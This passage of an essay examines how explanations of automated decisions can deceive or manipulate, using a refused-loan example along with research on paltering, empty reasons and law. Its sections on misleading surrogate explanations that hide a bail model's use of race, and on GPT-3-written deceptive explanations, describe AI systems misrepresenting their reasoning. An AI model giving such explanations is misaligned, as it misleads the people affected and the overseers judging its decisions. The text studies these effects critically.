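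Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much wider account of deception in 1977. In their account, one person can deceive another by causing or merely allowing them to gain or keep a false belief, or to lose or fail to gain a true one, which makes eight kinds of deception. They also thought people could deceive unintentionally. By this standard, almost every explanation deceives, since it leaves the recipient without some true belief.

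Critics reply that ignorance is different from error. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia does not hold a false belief about it, as someone who thinks it is Riga does. Thomas Carson's 2010 definition of deception accordingly requires the deceiver to cause or sustain a false belief on purpose. He uses "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not this is intended. Carson's terms suit explanations better, because they distinguish a lender that leaves Alice uninformed from one that leaves her misinformed.

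They give the following results for the three answers to Alice and for a letter with no reasons.

| What the lender tells Alice | False statement? | False belief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your income was too low. With €15,000 more you would have qualified." | No | Probably, that nothing else counted | Misleading, and deceptive if the lender intended it |
| "Where you live played no part." | Yes | Yes, about her postcode | A lie if the lender knew better |
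| The full calculation, without the origin of the postcode list | No | No | Withholding |
| "We have refused your application." | No | No | Mere silence about the reasons |

When the lender gives the full calculation, Alice knows that a list exists and can ask who drew it up. She at least knows that she hasn't heard any reasons if the lender gives none. But the lender can also deceive her by staying silent. Suppose she writes, "I take it that my address didn't matter," and the lender notices the mistake and lets it stand so that she won't complain. Chisholm and Feehan would call this deception by omission.

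The word "lie" often fits automated explanations badly. Suppose that software writes "Where you live played no part" in a letter to Alice because it relies on a surrogate that omits the postcode, and the employee who signs the letter believes it. Nobody has lied, yet Alice is as badly misinformed as if somebody had. An employee who knowingly programmed the false sentence would be lying to everyone who received it. How much to blame the lender depends on what its staff believed and intended, but the quality of the explanation can be judged by what a reasonable recipient would conclude from it alone.

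### How a true answer implies a false one

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in the 1960s and 1970s how people convey more than they say. He argued that people in a conversation normally assume the others are cooperating, and he set out maxims for what cooperation involves. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for, and be relevant and clear. A listener who assumes the speaker is following these maxims can infer things the speaker left unsaid. Grice called such an implied message an implicature.

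Alice can reason from "your income was too low" as follows.

1. I asked why the lender refused me, and this is its answer.
2. The lender is presumably trying to give me as much relevant information as I need.
3. If something else had made a large difference, I would need to know about it.
4. The lender knows what counted and could have added it in a few words.
5. It added nothing, so nothing else of note counted.

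People make this inference so quickly that they rarely notice it. It is reasonable, because without it every answer would have to list everything that did not matter. Alice's inference goes wrong because the second step is false, and the lender is exploiting her assumption that it is cooperating.

The inference also fails if Alice has grounds to doubt one of the steps. She might know that the lender limits its letters to one reason, or that the person on the phone can see only part of her file. In either case, she could conclude little from the absence of other reasons.

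A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. "Your income was too low, among other factors" is consistent, and it stops Alice from concluding that income was the only factor. But "We refused you solely because of your income, among other factors" contradicts itself, because "solely" states what "Your income was too low" only implies. Checking whether a claim can be cancelled in this way therefore helps show whether a letter states it or only implies it.

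Cancelling one implicature can leave others in place. Alice would still expect the lender to name the most important factor and leave out the minor ones, so she might guess that "other factors" meant her three years in the job. And if the lender added the phrase to every letter, including those to people whose income was the only problem, it would tell her nothing about her own case. The lender could replace the false implication with the truth in a sentence that is hardly any longer: "Your income was too low, and you also lost points for your postcode."

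The second sentence of the lender's reply, "With €15,000 more you would have qualified", also has an implicature. It leaves open other ways of qualifying, but people often hear "if" as "only if". A child told "If you tidy your room, you can watch a film" will assume that there is no film otherwise. Alice may likewise assume that she can get a loan only by earning more, although moving to an unlisted postcode would also be enough.

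What an answer implies depends on the question. If Alice had asked, "How much more would I have to earn?", "€15,000" would be a complete answer and would imply nothing about her postcode. If she had asked, "Did my address count against me?", the reply "Your income was too low" would come close to a denial.

Some philosophers who draw on Grice think that a speaker who deliberately implies a falsehood is lying, even if the words are true. Most prefer to reserve "lying" for false statements. The definition makes little difference to Alice, who ends up with the same false belief either way, but it can matter a good deal to the lender, because people find it much easier to mislead someone when they don't have to call it a lie.

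### Experiments on paltering

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, examined this preference in two pilot studies and six experiments. They distinguish paltering from failing to correct a false impression that someone already has.

In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Everyone could tell the truth, which gave them a 30% chance of a sale and a $1 bonus. Half could also lie that the car "has never had problems", which raised the chance to 80%. The other half could also palter, or mislead the buyer with true statements, by replying that the car drove very smoothly and had started the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. This raised the chance to 60%. Although paltering was less likely than lying to earn the bonus, 71% of those who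 could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. People also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 compared with 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

Paltering also works. In another experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned to develop it commercially. When each student asked about the plan, the buyer either told the truth, lied that the plan was housing, or paltered with a reply such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards, the students learned the buyer's real plan.

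| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Average price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled nearly as many sellers as the lie and lowered their price nearly as much. No difference between the two was statistically significant, though with about 27 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. Both tactics had a large effect compared with the truth. Before the sellers learned the buyer's plan, those who had been told the truth trusted the buyer no more than the others did.

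Rogers and colleagues then compared how sellers and buyers judged the same paltering in an imaginary car sale with 258 participants. Those playing the seller rated their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7, while those playing the buyer rated the seller's at 2.49. However, the researchers told the buyers that the seller had knowingly withheld facts while creating the opposite impression, and this wording may have made their ratings harsher.

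The last comparison comes from 98 pairs of people who negotiated over land by online chat. Buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, but sellers who later learned the facts rated it at 2.8. Buyers instructed to be honest also rated themselves higher than sellers did, at 6.1 compared with 4.6, so people seem to think well of their own honesty in general. The gap was wider in the paltering group, at 2.2 points compared with 1.5, but the difference between the two gaps was only marginally significant.

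In the same experiment, even before anyone discovered the paltering, negotiations broke down in 15% of the pairs in the paltering group and 2% of the pairs in the honest group. Palterers who reached a deal made about 16% more profit, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers included the failed negotiations. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway, perhaps because they thought avoiding false statements was enough.

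A direct question made paltering seem less ethical, even to the people doing it. In a final experiment with 255 participants, sellers who had paltered about a car's engine rated their own ethics at 2.74 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.41 if the buyer had not.

Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. About half (52%) reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21% who reported telling outright lies. Nearly a third considered their palters honest, but only 5% considered their lies honest. This survey deserves more caution than the experiments. Researchers have accused co-author Francesca Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who collected the data for their joint work, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she helped collect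 data for the survey but not for the experiments. The fourth does not know.

Participants in these studies were negotiating, mostly for small or imaginary stakes, and people expect some self-interest from the other side. Alice might trust a formal letter from a lender more. She is also much less likely to learn what it left out, since the researchers told every deceived participant the truth and the lender has no reason to do so. If staff who draft refusal letters are at all like the palterers, they will judge a letter honest because each sentence is true. To find out whether its letters mislead people, a lender should instead show them to people outside the company, ask what they conclude, and compare the answers with the rule.

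### Why silence should not deceive

Economists have a well-known argument that withholding information shouldn't deceive anyone. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. The argument depends on the recipient being suspicious. A firm with good news will want to share it, so a customer who hears nothing should assume the news is bad.

Suppose there are five equally common types of firm, whose products have quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own quality and can either prove it for free or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Customers will pay €1 for each point of quality they expect.

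At first, customers assume that a silent firm is average, so they pay €3. Firms with quality 4 and 5 can get more by disclosing their quality, so they do. That leaves only firms with quality 1, 2 and 3 silent, and once customers realise this, they pay only the average of those three. This continues until only firms with quality 1 are silent.

| Firms still silent | What customers pay a silent firm | Firms that now gain by disclosing |
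|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | €3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | €2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | €1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | €1 | None |

In the end, only the worst firm stays silent, and customers correctly infer from its silence that it is the worst. The firms deceive nobody, and no law is needed to make them disclose.

The argument holds only if customers keep revising their estimate of a silent firm's quality. If they go on paying a silent firm €3, only the firms with quality 4 and 5 disclose. The firm with quality 3 gets €3 either way. The firms with quality 1 and 2 stay silent, and their customers overpay by €2 and €1 respectively.

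A few suspicious customers reduce the reward for hiding bad news, but they are not enough to prevent it. Suppose half of customers always pay €3 for a silent firm's product, while the other half reason correctly. If the firms with quality 1 and 2 are silent, the careful half pay €1.50, so a silent firm receives an average of €2.25. The firm with quality 2 would get only €2 by disclosing, so it stays silent.

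*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game between senders, who held private information, and receivers, who had to act without it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the argument predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their decisions. How much a sender withheld was closely related to how that sender expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average.

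### Why recipients of explanations are worse placed

The receivers in that game knew that the sender had information and might be hiding it. Everyone knows that a product has some level of quality, so a customer can notice when a firm does not mention it. Alice is in a worse position because she does not know that lists of postcodes exist, so she cannot be suspicious when an explanation leaves them out.

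The lender's letter gives a reason and even a figure, so nothing appears to be missing. The reason is a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The applicant would probably have been more suspicious if the letter had given no reason.

Even if Alice had heard of postcode lists, she might not be able to work out whether her lender uses one. Suppose that one lender in ten uses such a list and that none of the ten mentions postcodes in its letters. Her letter then gives her no evidence either way, so she should still put the chance that her lender uses a list at only 10%. The other nine could expose the tenth by announcing that they ignore postcodes. But they would benefit only if applicants cared whether lenders use postcodes, and no lender could list everything it ignores.

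Lenders also face weaker market pressure to disclose. The firm with quality 5 discloses because it gets a better price, but a lender gains little from writing more informative refusal letters, since the people who read them are applicants it has turned down.

Feedback might have made the receivers more suspicious, but it is scarce too. Someone who buys a bad product usually finds out, whereas Alice could reapply with a higher salary, get the loan and never learn that the postcode penalty existed. The economists' argument also assumes that every disclosure is true, but Alice cannot check what the lender tells her.

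An article on the economics website VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers to understand what silence means. Lenders could explain their decisions on a standard form that lists the usual types of input, such as income, employment, address and payment history, with a box beside each to show whether it counted against the applicant. Alice would notice an empty box beside "address" and know what to ask. The form would not help with inputs it doesn't list, and a lender could still fill it in falsely. But people are more reluctant to lie than to mislead with true statements, and lies are easier to punish.

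### Half-truths and pure omissions in law

The US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a company that stored fuel oil, including a type with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur oil had declined. Its share price fell by 41%, and an investor, Moab, sued.

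Moab relied on a securities fraud rule that prohibits false statements and also prohibits leaving out an important fact if that makes "statements made" misleading. The court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning. Justice Sotomayor's opinion, which SCOTUSblog quotes, compares a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

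Moab argued that investors know companies must report important trends, so they take silence to mean there are none. This is Grice's inference applied to a legal duty. The court replied that a claim under this rule needs a statement that the omission made misleading, and that a duty to disclose does not automatically make silence misleading. It added that the securities regulator could still punish companies for breaking the duty itself.

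If the same distinction applied to refusal letters, "your income was too low" would be a half-truth, and a letter with no reasons would be a pure omission. A law that punished only half-truths would therefore encourage the lender to explain nothing. Protecting Alice would also require a duty to give reasons, which falls under the rules on credit and automated decisions.

Some laws do not cover half-truths. One such law was at issue in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson took out three loans from one bank, for $110,000, $20,000 and $89,000. After the bank failed, a company collecting its debts sent him a bill for about $269,000, including interest. He phoned to dispute it and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000, leaving out the other two loans. A jury convicted him of making false statements to influence a federal agency that insures bank deposits.

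Thompson argued that he had in fact borrowed $110,000, though he later borrowed more. The lower courts thought it was enough that his statements were misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the statute prohibits only "false" statements and a misleading statement can be true. It gave the example of a doctor who tells a patient, "I've done a hundred of these surgeries," when 99 of those patients died. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether Thompson's statements were false in context. Thompson conceded that if someone had asked him, "Did you borrow $269,000?", the same answer would have been false.

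Under a law worded like that one, the lender's first reply to Alice would probably be legally safe if she had asked only why it refused her, but riskier if she had asked whether her address counted. A recipient who suspects an explanation is incomplete is therefore better off asking narrow questions, which make a misleading answer harder to defend, but she can do this only if she already has some idea what might be missing.

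EU consumer law goes further than either of these American rules. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business misleads by omission if it leaves out important information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision about a transaction, and the omission is likely to lead the consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The same applies if the business hides the information or presents it unclearly or too late. The Directive doesn't require a false statement, a half-truth or proof of intent to deceive. It makes some allowance for limited space and time.

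The Directive's test is close to the test of importance for explanations, since both depend on what difference the missing detail would make. But the Directive concerns decisions about transactions, so it fits offers better than refusals. If the lender told Alice how to qualify for its 12% loan but didn't mention the 7% one, she might well take a loan she would otherwise have turned down. If she only wants to contest the postcode penalty, it is much less clear that the Directive covers her decision.

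## What explanations do to the people who receive them

The lender could also tell Alice, "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria." This is an empty explanation, meaning one that has the form of a reason but gives no information. Alice already knew from the refusal that she had not met the criteria. The sentence is true and implies nothing false about her postcode, so the main danger is that it makes her more willing to accept the refusal. The best-known evidence that empty reasons have this effect comes from an experiment conducted at a photocopier.

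### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, suspected that people often respond to the form of a request without taking in its meaning. They tested this on 120 people at the City University of New York. As each person was about to pay for their photocopies, an experimenter with 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go first, using one of three wordings.

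- No reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- Empty reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?"
- Real reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I'm in a rush?"

The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of people who agreed.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
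|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues thought that people agreed out of habit to favours that came with a reason. When the favour was more inconvenient, people seemed to pay attention to the reason itself, and an empty reason did not make them more likely to agree.

Weller warns that a deployer might soothe people with empty explanations, but he cites only the figures for the small favour. The figures for the large favour fit Alice's case better, because losing a loan matters much more than a short wait at a copier. Those figures suggest that an empty reason would not placate her.

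The study may not be much of a guide. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the two rows and found that 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one. Agreement was therefore 12.5 percentage points higher with an empty reason than with none, but the standard error, a measure of how far chance could throw the estimate off, was 11 points. For small favours alone, the difference was 33 points with a standard error of 14. That difference is statistically significant by the usual test, but a small study with many possible comparisons will often produce a significant result. Gelman says that these data are too noisy to establish the effect, not that the effect is unreal.

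Valerie Folkes repeated the experiment with some changes for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In two studies at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, she failed to reproduce the original result. In another, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was feeling really sick, so they had evidently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular lesson that any reason will do.

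### Empty explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and Kremer looked for the same effect in software that recommends food (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). They divided 30 people into groups that received no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations appeared to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a considerable difference.

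Later results conflict. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which empty explanations increased trust when participants thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. Another found that empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. In a third, they greatly increased agreement with an AI classifier. If people do trust human authors more, Alice might accept an empty sentence more readily in a letter signed by a staff member than on a screen.

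*Beyond Satisfaction* followed an earlier study by the same researchers, in which online workers solved chess puzzles with help from an AI assistant. People who received useful explanations did significantly better on tests than people who received empty ones. Asking participants about trust might not have revealed this difference.

A bad explanation can also discourage people from following an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to use an AI's prediction to help them judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received a "bogus" explanation, designed to sound plausible without being true of the AI. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions, and perhaps the explanation gave them something to disagree with.

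Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found a similar effect with an image classifier. When its explanations made little sense to people, people significantly underestimated how often it was right, even though they had used it themselves. This is a problem for honest deployers, because a system can work well by relying on patterns that look strange to people, and explaining it faithfully might then lead them to trust it less than they should.

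### Hiding race from law students

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested explanations that hid what people would most object to. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about criminal defendants a system for bail decisions should use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the system to consider whether a defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court.

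The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but not jail history or missed court dates. It predicted correctly for 83% of defendants in a test set. They also built three surrogate models to explain it, each with fidelity above 97%. In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the real model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

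| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail history and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with both | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the welcome factors | Absent | Shown | 88% |

Hiding race and gender made a very large difference, but adding the welcome factors while race and gender were visible made almost none. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, the students' comments suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender and decided accordingly.

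Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little. The 9.1% is presumably one student in eleven, and one more would have doubled the figure. But the gap between about 10% and 70% or more is too wide to dismiss. The experiment also supports the case for faithful explanations, because the students who saw the real model recognised its problem and rejected it, and only those whose explanation hid the problem failed to do so.

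### False explanations written by a language model

The law students received formal rules. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations in ordinary prose, written by OpenAI's GPT-3, a model much weaker than today's. The 1,192 American participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a sentence or two defending it.

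For news headlines, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The explanation therefore made the wrong label more convincing, although the label itself had the larger effect.

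The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, is less well supported. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and they measured persuasion by how far people moved from their first rating. Someone who already believes a true headline can't move much further when an honest explanation confirms it. The trivia materials also contain a mistake. The paper's example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines do not depend on this item.

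People who did well on a test of careful reasoning were not significantly better protected against deception. Those who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. People were better at resisting explanations with faulty logic. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation would not have proved the label even if it had been true.

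Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but this would not protect Alice from a false claim, such as that the pass mark is 12 points, because the refusal would follow logically from it.

### Trust junk

A deployer may not need false statements to win unjustified trust. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether true but irrelevant details would make people trust a system that plainly did not deserve it. "Trust junk" is material that raises trust in a model but has no meaningful connection to how the model works.

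Their model predicts whether candidates will pass the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most of the 20,000 candidates in its data passed, it is right 93.7% of the time. A model that predicted a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time.

The researchers recruited 83 people online. Each looked at eight candidates, saw the model's prediction for each, and judged whether the candidate would pass. A baseline group of 28 saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about the model, such as the well-known university where its developers worked. A second group, of 27, also saw statistics about its accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and short profiles of three similar candidates.

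People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group, and they were more satisfied with the explanation. When they misjudged a candidate, they had followed the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others.

The baseline group rated the model's fairness with respect to race at 3.9 out of 7 on average, while each of the other groups rated it at 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. Twelve of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. The baseline group was also the most likely to say that important information was missing. Extra details seem to have made people less suspicious, as a half-truth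 can. Only three of the 83 participants came close to describing how the model worked.

Correll and colleagues describe every component of these explanations as technically correct, but the explanations were inaccurate in what they implied. Showing a candidate's grades and family income implied that the model used them, and it did not. For the three similar candidates, the display gave their real exam results and left out the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model failed every Black man.

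The explanations were also incomplete, despite their length. No group received the one sentence that describes the whole model: "It predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass." Fuller explanations helped people in the song recommendation study because the extra details described how the system worked, whereas the extra details here described other things.

The researchers deliberately chose an extreme model. Nobody saw a faithful explanation, so the study does not measure how much one would have helped, though the law students' rejection of the real bail model suggests that it would have helped a great deal. Participants were also judging strangers. Someone the model had failed might look harder at the reasons, or might give up sooner when faced with so many charts.

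### Explaining a court ruling

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, summarises the results of a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. All scores below are out of 7.

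| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are sizeable changes in a fairly large sample, though people may behave differently when they have lost a real case. Even with an explanation, the average participant leaned slightly towards appealing.

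Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People can feel respected without learning anything that would help them judge the ruling, though the release presents the finding as good news for courts. None of the three groups received an empty or false explanation, so the results don't show whether one would have raised trust just as much.

Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of them appeal, whether or not their ruling was wrong. The court then tries a soothing explanation, which makes everybody less likely to appeal, and an informative one, which helps people see whether the court made a mistake.

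| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Soothing explanation | 45 | 405 | 450 |
| Informative explanation | 80 | 370 | 450 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter and spare many people an appeal they would lose. But the soothing explanation leaves 55 wrong rulings unchallenged, 15 more than with no explanation, while the informative one leaves only 20. A court that counted only appeals could not tell the two explanations apart. The Dublin figures do not distinguish them either, because the release reports no comparison between correct and mistaken rulings.

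There is reason to expect mistakes in AI-assisted rulings. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI models argued opposite sides of real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, and a third acted as judge. By varying which model argued which side, the researchers found that the quality of the arguments significantly influenced the AI judges. A litigant could therefore lose because the other side had a better AI system, and an explanation that set out the winning arguments would look reasonable without revealing this. Good advocacy also sways human judges, and the experiment was a simulation with no human judge, so it does not establish how often AI-assisted rulings are wrong.

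*Enabling contestation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation on AI in courts, treats explanations mainly as a way for litigants to challenge what an AI system contributed to their case. On that view, a fall in appeals is a warning sign until someone has checked that the people who chose not to appeal had no good grounds. A court could check by having independent judges review random samples of unappealed rulings from before and after it introduced explanations, then comparing the error rates.

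### When explanations reduce misplaced reliance

Explanations do not always make people more credulous. In the film-review experiment, showing people which words were relevant made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. They had the whole review in front of them, so they could check the highlighted words against it.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested another remedy on six more law students, who could explore the bail model by asking for different explanations of it, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result is close to the 9.1% for students who saw the model itself and far from the 88% for those who saw the most misleading explanation. The students already knew to ask about race, whereas Alice would have to think of asking about postcodes.

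How much an explanation can help also depends on what people already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people problems with solutions from a language model, and asked whether they could have solved each problem themselves. People who knew the answer could judge the solution without an explanation. Those who had no idea how to solve the problem judged the solution much better when they saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, than when they saw only the solution. This is encouraging, because people usually need explanations most when they can't work out the answer. But people can read the steps of a solution, whereas a refused loan applicant can't inspect the lender's rule unless the lender discloses it.

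People with some knowledge may also ignore explanations. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, some participants dismissed or overlooked the explanations because they felt they understood the topic. Their trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation. One gives a single value that would have changed the decision, such as an income of €55,000, and the other gives a range. Only the ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the AI, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key information about the case. Participants may have become more cautious because they could tell that something was missing. In the bail and bar exam studies, nothing in the misleading explanations revealed the omission.

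Timing could matter as well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations for an AI's answer without examining them closely. It proposes giving such explanations only when a user's trust is low, when they might keep the user from rejecting good advice and might be read more critically. This policy could suit a doctor who uses an AI assistant every day, but it would be dangerous in lending, because the applicants who least trust a decision are often those with the best reason to challenge it.

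### Trust as a measure of a good explanation

Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. In the bail experiment, students' trust was highest with the surrogate that left out race and gender and falsely included jail history as a factor. It was lowest with the real model, the only fully accurate description any student saw.

Better questionnaires would not solve this problem. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* criticises the usual rating scales as unreliable and open to bias, and recommends observing whether people rely on a system. That is an improvement, but the bar exam participants who saw the most trust junk both rated the model higher and relied on it more.

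Trust also depends on factors other than the explanation. In an online experiment with 929 people, the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer examined decisions about who should receive limited resources. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted trust and perceived fairness better than any other single factor, including the system's transparency. A lender that surveyed its customers might therefore find high trust mainly because it had approved most of them.

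Trust is still worth measuring if the experiment includes both trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. A useful score is the share of people who accept sound decisions minus the share who accept faulty ones. If both shares start at 50%, an explanation that raises both to 80% leaves the score at zero. An explanation that raises acceptance of sound decisions to 80% and lowers acceptance of faulty ones to 20% increases the score to 60 points, although average trust has not changed. The bail and bar exam experiments each used only a bad model, so they could show that trust was misplaced but not whether a better explanation would help people tell good models from bad.

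The lender could run such a test before it sends a new letter to real applicants. It would write letters about 100 invented refusals, 50 based on a mistake such as an old address, and ask people outside the company which refusals they would challenge. If readers of the new letter challenged fewer refusals of both kinds, the letter would be pacifying them. A good letter would lead them to challenge more of the 50 mistaken refusals and fewer of the others.

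## What makes an explanation manipulative

The sentence "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" is true and unlikely to lead Alice to believe anything false, so it does not deceive her. But if the lender chose it because it makes people less likely to complain, many would call it manipulative. Manipulation is evidently broader than deception. Not every influence is manipulative, though, because almost anything a lender writes to an applicant affects what she thinks or does, and much of that influence is harmless.

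### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with coercion and rational persuasion. A lender that threatened to damage Alice's credit record if she complained would be coercing her. If it showed her the full calculation and argued that the refusal was fair, it would be persuading her rationally. Manipulation falls between the two, but so do many innocent influences. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which makes a good impression but is hardly evidence of what someone is like day to day.

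In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On this account, the lender is manipulating Alice, because she cannot see from its letter that it left out her postcode to avoid a complaint.

The account does not easily cover tactics that people use openly, such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. The lender could end its letter, "Complaints usually take six months, and most fail." If both claims are true, the lender is hiding neither the facts nor its wish to put her off. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) reports another objection. If an influence stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to educate victims, though disciplining manipulators might be fairer.

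*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a later paper by the same three scholars, adds that online manipulators exploit vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. Everyone has some of these vulnerabilities, while others come from circumstances such as poverty or from a person's own history. The lender might discover that applicants who are behind on their rent rarely question a refusal if it comes with an offer of a more expensive loan. For Susser and colleagues, exploiting a vulnerability is a means of influencing someone covertly, and the covertness makes it manipulation. Other writers treat the exploitation itself as the defining feature. Klenk objects that people can exploit a vulnerability openly. A manager's warning that an employee will suffer professionally unless she goes along with his improper wishes, for example, looks more like coercion than manipulation.

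Klenk himself defines manipulation by the influencer's aims, as influence that is meant to be effective but is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. In his example, a politician uses a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up xenophobia, not because it shows voters a reason to support him. By this standard, the lender manipulates Alice if it picks "your income was too low" to prevent complaints and does not care whether the sentence helps her understand the refusal. It makes no difference whether she notices, has any particular weakness or ends up worse off.

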